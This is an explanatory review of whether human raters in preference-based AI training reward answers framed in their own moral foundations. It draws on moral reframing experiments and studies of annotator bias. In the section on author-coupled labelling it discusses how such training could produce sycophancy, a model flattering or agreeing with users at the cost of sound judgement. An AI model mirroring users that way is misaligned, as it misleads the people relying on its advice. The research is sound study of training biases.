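# Whether human raters reward AI outputs that echo their own moral foundations

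## What would it mean for raters to reward their own morals?

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgement. People called raters, some of them paid and others ordinary users giving feedback, read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then adjust the chatbot's language model (the program that generates its text) to produce more answers like the ones raters picked. Psychologists have found that moral commitments vary from person to person in fairly regular ways. If raters tend to pick answers that argue in their own moral terms, training could teach a model to supply those terms, which is a different skill from reasoning well about a moral problem.

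Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to turn down a promotion in another city to stay near a father who can no longer manage alone, and gets two answers. Both advise staying, but also suggest asking the father what he wants and finding out whether the employer would hold the post for a year. One argues from the father's fear and loneliness, and from fairness to a sister who has done all the caring until now. The other argues that family members should stand by each other, that children owe a parent respect, and that caring for an ageing body is almost sacred. Both respond about equally well to the objection that a career matters too.

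Suppose two raters compare these answers. One cares a great deal about suffering and fairness but hardly sees loyalty, authority or purity as moral matters. This rater would presumably pick the answer about loneliness and the sister. The other gives all five concerns roughly equal weight, and this rater's choice is harder to predict because both answers appeal to things the rater values.

No published study appears to have measured raters' moral concerns and had them rate AI answers that differed only in moral framing. The evidence comes from related experiments, and applying their results to AI training is an inference.

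### From a choice to a changed model

Preference-based training adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chatbot writes two answers to a prompt and a rater chooses one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score predicting how much people will like it. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

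The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry rule. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks it over a rival is its share of the two strengths added together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule as

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns it into the form that *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses for language models:

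$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, people are expected to pick each answer half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change them. Training fits the scores to people's choices by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all pairs of a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. If 70% of raters pick the answer about loneliness and the sister, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

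The formula does not record why a rater chose one answer over another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the score stands for whatever features of an answer the rater was going by, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward a wrong answer for its confidence. A gap of 0.85 has the same effect on the chatbot's training whether it comes from raters who like talk of care or from raters who spotted a better argument.

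### Moral foundations theory

The main reason to expect the two raters to differ comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, people everywhere share a small set of moral concerns, called foundations, but weigh them differently. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment, and call the other three "binding" because they hold groups together.

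For years, the standard measure was the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes as having two halves. In one half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide what is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other, they say whether they agree with moral statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. The answers give each respondent a score on each foundation.

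Those scores vary with politics. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, reported across four studies that liberals, in the American sense, endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives drew on all five more equally. Haidt and Graham (2007) wrote in *When morality opposes justice* that when conservatives speak of loyalty, authority and purity, liberals "hear talk about theta waves". If that is right, a liberal rater might find the answer about family and respect irrelevant rather than weak.

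Two large reviews found the expected difference between liberals and conservatives. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) pooled 89 samples. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) included 46 studies covering 96,851 people in 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

The fairness foundation drew criticism from some who said the questionnaire neglected concern about inequality, and from others who argued that rewarding people in proportion to what they contribute was a separate concern. Atari and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire as the MFQ-2, which has 36 statements that respondents rate from 1 to 5 for how well each describes them. It replaces fairness with equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards in line with merit). The two correlated weakly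 across 19 nations (0.21 on average), and they are related to political orientation in opposite directions.

| Foundation | The concern, in brief | Castilla-Estévez: correlation with right-wing identity | Atari and colleagues: weight in predicting conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding harm to others | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Fairness (original scale) | Fair treatment | −0.24 | (divided) |
| Equality | Equal treatment and outcomes | (not measured) | −0.57 |
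| Proportionality | Reward according to merit | (not measured) | +0.30 |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | +0.28 | +0.24 |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | +0.39 | +0.55 |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily or spiritual degradation | +0.36 | +0.13 |

The two columns of numbers are on different scales. Castilla-Estévez analyzed each foundation separately, while Atari and colleagues entered all six at once. The split in fairness still matters for anyone writing test answers. "It's only fair to your sister" could mean that siblings should carry equal shares or that she has earned a rest, and its political appeal may depend on which meaning a rater hears.

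Researchers disagree about how well the scales hold across cultures. Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means roughly that people with the same underlying concern would give the same answers whichever group they belong to. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review, reports that the five-factor model of the original questionnaire failed to converge in a study of 27 countries, meaning that the statistical procedure could not settle on a solution. It also reports that invariance failed between Iranian and American samples. By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz, 2019) found that the five-factor structure fitted data from 30 Western and non-Western societies, though individual items carried different weight in the two groups.

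The MFQ-2 does better, with five of its six scales meeting the usual threshold for comparing nations. Purity missed it because nearly 40% of the parameters that set its items' baseline answers differed between nations, against a limit of 25%. Its least stable item, which likens the human body to a temple, is uncomfortably close to the line about the father's ageing body. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025), which re-analyses data from trainee teachers in Ghana, notes that independent checks are still few. For German speakers, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) have so far published only a protocol, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*.

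Other critics accept the questionnaires but question what the political gap means. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale asked people in Britain and the United States to compare concrete moral violations instead of rating abstract principles, and found that left and right relied on much the same foundations. Raters choosing between two AI outputs are doing something closer to this task than to a questionnaire. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, Voelkel and Brandt (2018) tested whether the gap reflects rivalry between political camps. Across two experiments with 958 people, they found that it depends on which group the moral questions are about.

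Another objection, from inside the theory, appears in the philosopher Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *The Argument and Some Objections*. It concerns research on moral reframing, the practice of arguing for a position in the audience's moral terms. He argues that conservatives give the foundations similar weight in surveys, rather than ranking purity above harm, so a purity argument should strike them as no better a match than a harm argument.

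Applied to raters, this predicts that liberals would favour the answer built on care and fairness, while conservatives would be nearly indifferent between that answer and the one about family and respect. If conservatives did strongly favour the second answer, the weight they give each foundation would not explain it, though they might be recognising the way their own side talks.

### Verdict, vocabulary and reasoning

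A rater who picks an answer may be rewarding its verdict, meaning the conclusion it reaches. The rater may instead be rewarding its moral vocabulary, meaning the concerns it appeals to in its wording, or the quality of its reasoning. A rough way to keep these apart is to write rater $u$'s score for an answer as

$$r_u = a_u V + b_u M + c_u Q,$$

where $V$ is how well the verdict matches the rater's own, $M$ is how well the vocabulary matches, and $Q$ is how good the reasoning is. This is bookkeeping, and real judgements surely don't add up so neatly. Still, it shows what the example about the father is for. The two answers tie on $V$ and $Q$, so any steady preference between them has to come from $b_u$. When an experiment offers a conservative answer and a liberal answer that differ in conclusion and wording at once, a preference for one of them gives a blend of $a_u$ and $b_u$, and nobody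 can say how much of each. Self-agreement, the tendency to favour the answer that matches one's own beliefs or values, covers both.

Vocabulary and reasoning are harder to separate than the formula implies. A rater who believes that children owe their parents respect can fairly mark down an answer that never mentions it, because to that rater the answer has left out a reason. A better test of self-agreement would be whether raters forgive a bad argument when it is made in their own moral terms, or prefer an answer that addresses only their concerns over one that also covers other people's.

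Raters may also differ over what the task is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who wants emotional support might choose the answer about loneliness without having any view on the moral foundations.

Researchers can measure vocabulary by counting words from a list, which is the older method, but the psychologists Wang and Inbar warn that the results depend heavily on which words the list contains. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead had two separate instances of the language model Claude Opus 5 score 78 short answers to moral questions on each of the six MFQ-2 foundations, then averaged the two sets of scores. A similar procedure could check that two test answers differ in vocabulary, although a language model's judgments of what counts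 as purity talk would need to be checked against people's.

### Agreement with the rater or with the asker

The person who rates an answer may not be the person who asked the question. A paid rater might judge the two answers about a stranger's father and pick the one about family and respect because the rater prizes loyalty, regardless of the stranger's values. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so if the stranger's wording is unrelated to the rater's values, it can learn at most that answers appealing to loyalty tend to score well, even from many such choices.

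The situation changes under author-coupled labelling, where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. People leave traces of their values in what they write. One asker mentions church and grandparents, another the sister's burnout. The rater's preferences are then correlated with clues in the prompt, and a reward model can learn that talk of loyalty scores well after certain kinds of prompts. Raters' preference for their own morals can then lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

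Training on such choices could have no effect on a model's moral vocabulary if raters don't care about it, if opposite preferences cancel out, or if the choices are mostly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues make a serious case for noise. People often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters in tests on two datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But preferences formed on the spot can follow surface wording, and moral vocabulary is partly surface wording, so even raters without firm values might push a model in a consistent direction.

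A global tilt is a shift in the model's answers to everyone towards the values most common among its raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* describes training on one shared reward function as producing a model that reflects the preferences of the rater population, so a single reward model fitted to a lopsided pool should produce a tilt. A mirroring model gives different users different vocabulary, or different verdicts, according to what it infers about them. A tilted model would give everyone who asks about an ageing father the same kind of answer, while a mirroring model would talk to the churchgoer about duty and to the other user about burnout. Theory and experiment are needed to determine whether training strengthens such tendencies or only passes them on.

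Most of the later evidence measures raters' political ideology, which is a rough stand-in for their moral foundations. The strongest link that Castilla-Estévez found, a correlation of 0.39 between right-wing identity and authority, accounts for about 15% of the variation between people. If these traits follow a bell curve, someone on the right-hand half of the political scale has about a 63% chance of being in the upper half on authority and about a 55% chance of being in the lower half on care, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. The links are weaker still in more traditional cultures, and Kivikangas and colleagues found that they differ between Black and White respondents and look inflated among volunteers on YourMorals.org, the website that supplied much of the early data. Researchers can avoid the stand-in by giving raters the moral foundations questionnaire itself. In *D3CODE*,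 Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) did so with 4,309 people in 21 countries, who rated how offensive they found social media comments and then filled in the MFQ-2.

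## Are people won over by arguments put in their own moral terms?

Psychologists have not run the test on raters, but they have run a similar one on political arguments. In a typical moral reframing experiment, researchers write two arguments for the same position that appeal to different moral foundations. Each participant reads one of the arguments, chosen at random, and then reports how much they support the position.

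Most of the early experiments found that people moved further towards a position they opposed when the argument drew on values they held. Several later experiments, some of them larger, found no such effect. Only a few asked people to judge the argument itself, which is closer to what a rater does. Their results suggest that a mismatch with people's own moral vocabulary lowers their opinion of an argument more than a match raises it.

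### Experiments that found an effect

In 2013 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer compared two messages about protecting the environment, quoted in part in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023). One told readers to protect natural habitats and start caring about the environment. The other told them that purity was worth preserving and that they should be disgusted when people pollute the places where they live. Conservatives who read the purity message reported greener attitudes, more support for environmental laws and more belief in global warming than those who read the care message. A later study in Turkey also found that a purity message narrowed the political gap in environmental attitudes.

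These messages differ in their reasons as well as their wording. Disgust at a filthy neighbourhood and concern for a damaged habitat are different reasons for the same policy, and a reader could think one is the better reason without caring which moral foundation it belongs to.

Feinberg and Willer went on to test four other issues, in experiments they published in 2015.

| Position | Readers | Argument matched to the other side | Comparison | Effect on support, in points out of 5 |
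|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 258 | Uninsured people spread disease (purity) | Health care is a right (fairness) | Conservatives +0.38 |
| Keep military spending high | 306 | The military helps poor people get ahead (fairness) | The military unites the nation and keeps it great (loyalty, authority) | Liberals +0.52 |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 261 | Same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans (loyalty) | Everyone deserves equal treatment (fairness) | Conservatives +0.58 |
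| Make English the official US language | 278 | It would spare immigrants discrimination (fairness) | An article about neckties | Liberals +0.42 |

The effects are estimated for readers one standard deviation to the left or right of the average participant. Because the samples leaned liberal, the "conservatives" in the health-care experiment are only slightly conservative, scoring about 4.7 on a scale where 4 means moderate and 7 very conservative. The estimates are also imprecise. For the Affordable Care Act, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.72 points, and the effect on support for universal health care in general just missed statistical significance.

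The experiment on official English is the most useful of the four here, because participants also filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The fairness argument raised support by 0.48 points among people who scored high on fairness relative to the other foundations, but made no significant difference among those who scored low. So the effect varied with people's measured values as well as their politics. But the comparison text was about neckties, so the experiment doesn't show whether a loyalty argument would have persuaded the high scorers just as well.

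The biggest effects came from experiments on support for the 2016 US presidential candidates. Völkel and Feinberg (2016), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, showed 397 people one of two messages against Donald Trump about ten weeks before the vote. One accused Trump of disloyalty to the country and mentioned that he had avoided the Vietnam draft. The other accused him of discriminating against Muslims. Conservatives who read the loyalty message rated their likelihood of voting for him about 19 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale than those who read the fairness message. The choice of message made no significant difference among liberals or moderates. In a second experiment with 392 people, liberals supported Hillary Clinton less after a fairness-based attack than after a loyalty-based one.

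In this study, the two messages made different accusations and came with different photographs, one of American soldiers and one of Muslims demonstrating against terrorism. Conservatives who were unmoved by the fairness message may have disbelieved the accusation or not minded the policy. The study also had no group that read nothing about Trump, so the loyalty message may have lowered conservatives' support for him, or the fairness message may have raised it.

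Raters will often agree with both answers they are comparing, so it matters whether moral wording can strengthen a view someone already holds. Day and colleagues (2014) tested this by giving people one-sentence positions on five issues, including immigration and education, each worded around one of the five foundations. Participants wrote points in support of each position and then answered questions about their own views, while a control group answered the questions first. Among 569 people who read conservative positions, conservatives became more conservative after authority wording (by 0.39 standard deviations) and purity wording (0.26), but not after loyalty wording. Among 558 who read liberal positions, liberals became more liberal after care wording (0.27) and fairness wording (0.38).

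Wording an argument to match people's moral values can harden views they already hold. Kodapanakkal et al., in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, also report that moral framing makes people see an issue in more moral terms and leaves them less willing to compromise.

One of Day and colleagues' results doesn't fit the idea that people are won over by arguments in their own moral terms, though. Liberal positions worded around loyalty, authority or purity moved both liberals and conservatives by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The number of moral words people used in their own supporting points also correlated only weakly with their final attitudes, between −0.14 and 0.18.

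Other researchers put several foundations into one message. Kidwell and colleagues (2013) wrote a recycling appeal around loyalty, authority and purity, and found that it increased conservatives' recycling, with effects lasting over 14 weeks. Wolsko and colleagues (2016) wrote a similar appeal for conservation in general, based on civic duty and American tradition. Kim and colleagues report that, compared with a message about reducing harm, this appeal narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on conservation intentions, climate attitudes and donations.

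### Later tests found less

The Wolsko result has not held up well. In 2018, Crawford repeated the third of those experiments and did not reproduce the main findings. Crawford's study is unpublished but was preregistered, meaning the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection.

Kim and colleagues then ran their own preregistered test. They gave 705 American adults an environmental message built on loyalty, authority or purity, or a version with none of these. In a pilot study, 64% to 70% of people had picked out each message's intended foundation from six options, so the framing was recognisable. None of the three moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in conservation intentions or in wanting more information.

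Kim and colleagues suggest that appealing to a single moral foundation may not be enough to persuade conservatives, who draw on all of them. They also concede that their plain message, which mentioned "the places we live in", may have faintly suggested loyalty. They had no message based on care or fairness, so their experiment compares a plain text with one that adds binding vocabulary, rather than two answers that each use a moral vocabulary.

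Another preregistered experiment, *Green and Good?* (2024), measured people's moral foundations directly instead of guessing them from politics. Each of the 715 American adults received a short climate message based on one of the five foundations, or a control message with no moral argument. Matching the message to a person's values made no difference to support for environmental policies. Support was already high in most groups, though, so there may have been little room for it to rise.

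Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, judge the evidence positive overall but list several more studies that found little or no effect. Feinberg and Willer have replied that some of the failures may result from how researchers designed the messages, since a reframed argument has to stir the right moral emotions and sound right to its audience. That may well be true of some of them, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone checks that a message meets these conditions before finding out whether it worked.

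A newer explanation is that researchers have guessed people's values wrongly. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people. They found that care and compassion was the top moral value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages tailored to a person's actual top value modestly increased outcomes such as climate concern and policy support across the political spectrum. When the researchers assumed the wrong top value, the message backfired among moderates and conservatives.

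This fits Blumenau and Lauderdale's finding that people on the left and right rely on much the same moral foundations. If that finding carries over to raters, comparing liberal raters with conservative ones would miss much of the effect. A global tilt would also be more likely, because even a politically mixed pool could push a model towards the language of care if most raters put care first.

No meta-analysis of value matching seems to have been published yet. The nearest is a 2026 analysis of moral appeals in general by Sylvia Xu and colleagues. According to the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026), they found a small positive effect on behaviour, and no condition in which the effect was negative. Pushy wording weakened the effect. These findings don't show whether an appeal works better on people who hold the values it invokes.

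### Conversations and AI-written messages

In a conversation, unlike in a fixed message, a persuader can find out what a person values before making the case. Kalla and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, a preregistered field experiment on abortion with 1,034 voters. The 52 canvassers worked for the New England branch of Planned Parenthood, which provides and campaigns for abortion. They listened for the moral values of individual voters and fitted their appeals to those values. The conversations had large effects on people's interest in taking action, and there was some evidence of change in their policy attitudes.

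It is unclear whether the moral reframing caused the effect. Kalla and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which long canvassing conversations had no impact on abortion attitudes, but comparing two separate studies can't show that reframed conversations work better than otherwise identical ones without reframing. The canvassers also did more than reframe. KFF Health News describes them working a voter's values into a personal story, in a style of canvassing that relies on non-judgmental listening.

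Studies that tested moral arguments made by chatbots have had mixed results. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o talk with Americans about transgender rights in ways that fitted each person's morals, and support rose significantly. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) found that 1,200 Americans barely shifted after reading a text or talking to a chatbot about the environment. That experiment used moral foundations as one of four persuasion strategies, and some of its chatbots adapted to the user.

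Doudkin and colleagues also ran the experiment on participants simulated by a language model, and those did shift significantly. Studying raters' moral preferences by simulating the raters could therefore give misleading results.

Two 2024 experiments on single messages had different results. Matz and colleagues found gains from tailoring AI-written messages to people's psychological profiles. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), reports that Hackenburg and Margetts found GPT-4's messages persuasive, but that versions targeted at particular readers did not reliably beat good generic ones. A capable model's generic message may already be so good that tailoring adds little.

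The same survey describes an experiment by El Baff and colleagues that looks more like a rater's task. They had language models rewrite ineffective arguments to suit a liberal or a conservative worldview, and people rated the new versions as significantly more effective than the originals. But a language model would probably improve a weak argument whatever worldview it was writing for. Isolating the effect of the moral vocabulary would require comparing the liberal and conservative rewrites with each other, or with a rewrite not tailored to any worldview.

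*The Moral Debater* (2022) comes closer still to the right design. Liberals and conservatives evaluated generated arguments that stressed care and fairness, stressed the binding foundations, or had no moral steering. But the percentages reported for the judges are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests a panel of about twelve people, too few to support conclusions about raters.

### Why a match might help

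Researchers have offered several explanations for the effect, which lead to different predictions about how a rater would judge two unsigned AI answers that give the same advice. These predictions are inferences, since none of the experiments tested them with raters.

| Explanation | Who should prefer the matching answer | What should weaken the preference |
|---|---|---|
| The answer appeals to values the rater really holds | Raters who score high on that foundation, whatever their politics | Naming the value without giving a reason based on it |
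| The rater feels that the answer fits | Raters who say it reflects their values, rightly or wrongly | Showing the rater that the value doesn't support the advice |
| The answer seems to come from the rater's own side | Raters who identify with the camp that talks this way | Convincing the rater that the same neutral system wrote both |
| The answer is easier to read | Raters who often meet such language | Careful reading, or making the other answer equally familiar |

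The best evidence that people's real values matter comes from the official-English experiment, where the fairness argument worked on people who scored high on fairness, and from Reinero and colleagues, whose messages helped when they matched a person's actual top value.

The evidence for a felt match comes mostly from questions that Feinberg and Willer asked people after they had read an argument. Conservatives said that the loyalty case for same-sex marriage resonated more with their values than the fairness case did, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in their support. Liberals who read the fairness case for military spending became more likely to see the military as a force for fairness, which again accounted for part of the shift. But someone who has just been persuaded will probably also say that the argument fits their values, so the analysis can't establish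 whether the felt match or the persuasion came first.

The evidence is mixed on whether people listen more to their own side. Kim and colleagues cite two environmental studies in which messages from conservative sources worked better on conservatives, and two in which they did not. A phrase about American tradition could easily make an unsigned AI answer seem to come from a conservative source.

Ease of reading is the least directly tested explanation. It comes from research on persuasion, in which a message that suits its readers "feels right" and they transfer that feeling to the position it argues for. Feinberg and Willer tested a related possibility, that reframed arguments work because they are novel. When liberals read a fairness argument for military spending, how original they found it helped explain their shift, but it no longer did once the analysis included how much they saw the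 military as promoting fairness.

For AI training, the first explanation is the least worrying. A rater who values loyalty and prefers an answer that gives a good reason based on loyalty is at least responding to a reason. If the other explanations are right, a model could earn the same approval by learning phrases without improving its arguments.

### Judging the argument instead of the position

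Most of this research measures whether people changed their minds, usually about something they opposed. Raters judge answers instead, and they can think an answer excellent without changing their minds. They also often agree with it already or have no view. The few results in which people judged the argument itself are therefore the most directly relevant to AI training.

In Feinberg and Willer's military-spending experiment, liberals rated the fairness article as more convincing and persuasive than the loyalty and authority article by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, a bigger effect than the 0.52-point shift in their support for the policy. Conservatives rated the two articles about equally, with the fairness article slightly higher. Butterfill's objection predicts roughly this result for people who weigh all the foundations alike. Wolsko and colleagues did find higher perceived argument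 strength, according to *Green and Good?*, but that result comes from a line of work that Crawford later partly failed to replicate.

The most informative ratings come from *Green and Good?*. People read a climate message and rated how convincing, informative, powerful, meaningful, attention-grabbing and worth remembering it was. For the care and loyalty messages, the ratings depended on the reader's values. People who put little weight on care rated the care message below the control message, and people who put little weight on loyalty did the same with the loyalty message. Those who cared strongly about either foundation rated the matching message a little above the control, but the difference was not significant. Ratings of the fairness, authority and purity messages showed no such pattern.

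These effects are modest. People who scored one standard deviation higher on care or loyalty rated the matching message about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, relative to the control. If two answers' ratings were independent, an answer rated a quarter of a standard deviation above its rival would win roughly 57% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.28 under the Bradley–Terry rule. A gap of that size would be easy to miss in a small study, but a reward model trained on many thousands of choices could learn it.

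Persuasion researchers tend to distrust ratings like these. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, note that such ratings can overstate how much a message changes people. That objection matters much less here, because preference-based training rewards outputs that raters approve of, whether or not those outputs persuade them.

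When a rater has to choose between two morally worded answers, they pick the one that matches their own morals, whether they are rewarding the match or penalizing the mismatch. The distinction matters much more when a plain answer is also available. If raters mainly penalize moral language they don't share, the safest answer for a model to learn is one with little moral language of any kind. Training on such choices might therefore make a model's answers bland before it makes them echo raters' morals.

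The penalty also seems to come mainly from liberals. In *Green and Good?*, liberals rated the loyalty message below the control, while conservatives were indifferent. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes the same asymmetry for causes people already backed. Liberals were much less willing to support a message against separating migrant families when it used binding language. Conservatives backed a message for border control about equally in either moral language, and the researchers suggest conservatives may see both as compatible with their outlook.

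Suppose that liberal raters pick the answer based on care 70% of the time and conservative raters pick it half the time. A pool split evenly between them would choose it 60% of the time, which gives a score gap of about 0.41 in its favour. A politically balanced pool could therefore still tilt a model towards care, because the liberal raters favour it and the conservative raters have no overall preference. Real conservative raters may not be so indifferent, since conservatives in the candidate and same-sex marriage experiments did respond to whether an argument appealed to loyalty or fairness, at least in their attitudes.

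Raters' choices will also depend on what they think they are being asked. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla showed 249 American liberals two nearly identical environmental messages, one in liberal moral language and one in conservative, and asked which they would use to address a group of conservatives. The conservative wording was chosen by 73%, mainly because they thought it would work better. Yet participants overall felt more comfortable with the liberal wording when they considered their integrity. Of these experiments, this one looks most like a rater's choice between two answers.

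So people can set aside their own moral vocabulary when the task calls for it. Telling raters to judge what would help the user might make them less likely to favor answers that match their own moral views. It might also lead them to reward what they imagine the user wants to hear, which would move the AI towards mirroring its users.

People find this much harder when they have to write the argument themselves. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write a case for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, and offered those who succeeded a chance at a $50 bonus. Even so, 74% appealed to care or fairness and only 9% to loyalty, authority or purity. When 84 conservatives wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language, 70% appealed to loyalty, authority or purity and 8% to care or fairness. Some developers also pay people to write model answers for a chatbot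 to imitate, and those answers probably reflect more of the writers' moral vocabulary than any choice between two finished texts would. The same habit would reveal people's values in the prompts they write, which matters under author-coupled labelling.

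## Do a rater's politics and moral values change the scores they give?

Raters' politics and moral values do change the scores they give, though usually not by much. Researchers have measured the effect among people who label offensive comments and, more recently, among people who rate AI answers. Liberals and conservatives differ most on racist posts. When people rate AI answers, the gaps are small, and some would disappear if the same people chose between two answers instead of scoring each one.

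### Labelling offensive comments

Much of the evidence comes from content moderation, where companies train software on people's judgements of which comments are offensive. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts contained swear words but attacked nobody, five used African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without any swearing. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a scale of traditionalism, the belief that people should follow established norms, be obedient and respect their elders. The scale measures much of what the authority foundation covers, though it isn't a moral foundations questionnaire.

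| Rater's attitude | Correlation with offence at racist posts | At posts in African American English | At posts with swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | not significant | +0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | not significant | +0.25 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant | not significant |

If these traits follow a bell curve, a rater in the more traditional half of the sample has about a 58% chance of being in the half most offended by swearing, but a 43% chance of being in the half most offended by the racist posts. So traditional raters differed from the others over which posts were worse, not just in how strict they were overall, and reward models learn from such comparisons. However, the correlations use each person's average over five posts, and a single rating would be noisier.

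In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six people rating each post. This time conservatives and traditionalists did find the posts in African American English slightly more offensive. But these posts could also contain swearing, which traditional raters disliked in the first study, so the dialect may not explain the whole difference.

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) measured raters' moral foundations directly and analysed the D3CODE ratings, which come from 21 countries. Each person rated 35 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in scores, while country accounted for 2.9% and world region for 0.7%.

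Moral values explained a little of that individual variation. Raters who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments about 0.14 points more offensive, and those who scored one point above it on purity rated them 0.05 points more offensive. Ratings within a region typically had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points, so even the care effect is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

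Only two of the six moral foundations, care and purity, helped to explain the differences between regions. Some people choose high numbers on every scale, which could link their moral scores to their offensiveness scores without any moral judgement, but that habit should have produced a link for all six foundations.

Liberals tend to score higher on care and conservatives on purity, but raters who score higher on either foundation tend to take more offence. A study that recorded only politics could therefore miss an effect of moral values. Multiplying Castilla-Estévez's correlation between each foundation and right-wing identity by the matching slope gives −0.021 for care and +0.018 for purity, which almost cancel. This assumes that the correlations apply to these raters and that scores on the two foundations are about equally spread out.

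In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six clusters with similar moral profiles and divided the agreement within each cluster by its agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means the cluster has a distinctive view of what is offensive. One cluster scored 1.46, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that cluster's members endorsed the moral statements strongly or weakly. The cluster that endorsed the statements least scored 0.75, meaning its members agreed with outsiders more than with each other. The other four clusters were all close to 1.

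Grouping raters by world region worked better, with six of the eight regions scoring significantly above 1. Agreement, on a separate measure where 1 is perfect, was low in every group and reached only 0.18 in the most cohesive moral cluster. A person's moral profile is therefore a weak predictor of which comments will offend them.

Moral wording did not seem to divide raters much either. The dataset included about 500 comments chosen because a language tagger had detected moral sentiment in them, and raters from different regions disagreed less about these than about any other kind. They disagreed most about comments that mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. This fits the idea that raters react mainly to a comment's subject, but the tagger was automatic, and the researchers chose many of the other comments because they were contentious.

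Raters' values may also affect software trained on their labels. Davani and colleagues found that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Google, agreed slightly more with raters who scored high on care. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API's scores for posts in African American English correlated more closely with the racism ratings of traditional raters than with those of less traditional raters, though they describe this analysis as a pilot.

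### Rating AI answers about gender

Raters may judge a chatbot's answer differently from a social media comment written by a person. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings.

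The answers came from an open model with no safety filters, and many of the prompts came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. One was a question about why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid. To get a range of views, the researchers either gave the model no instruction or told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality.

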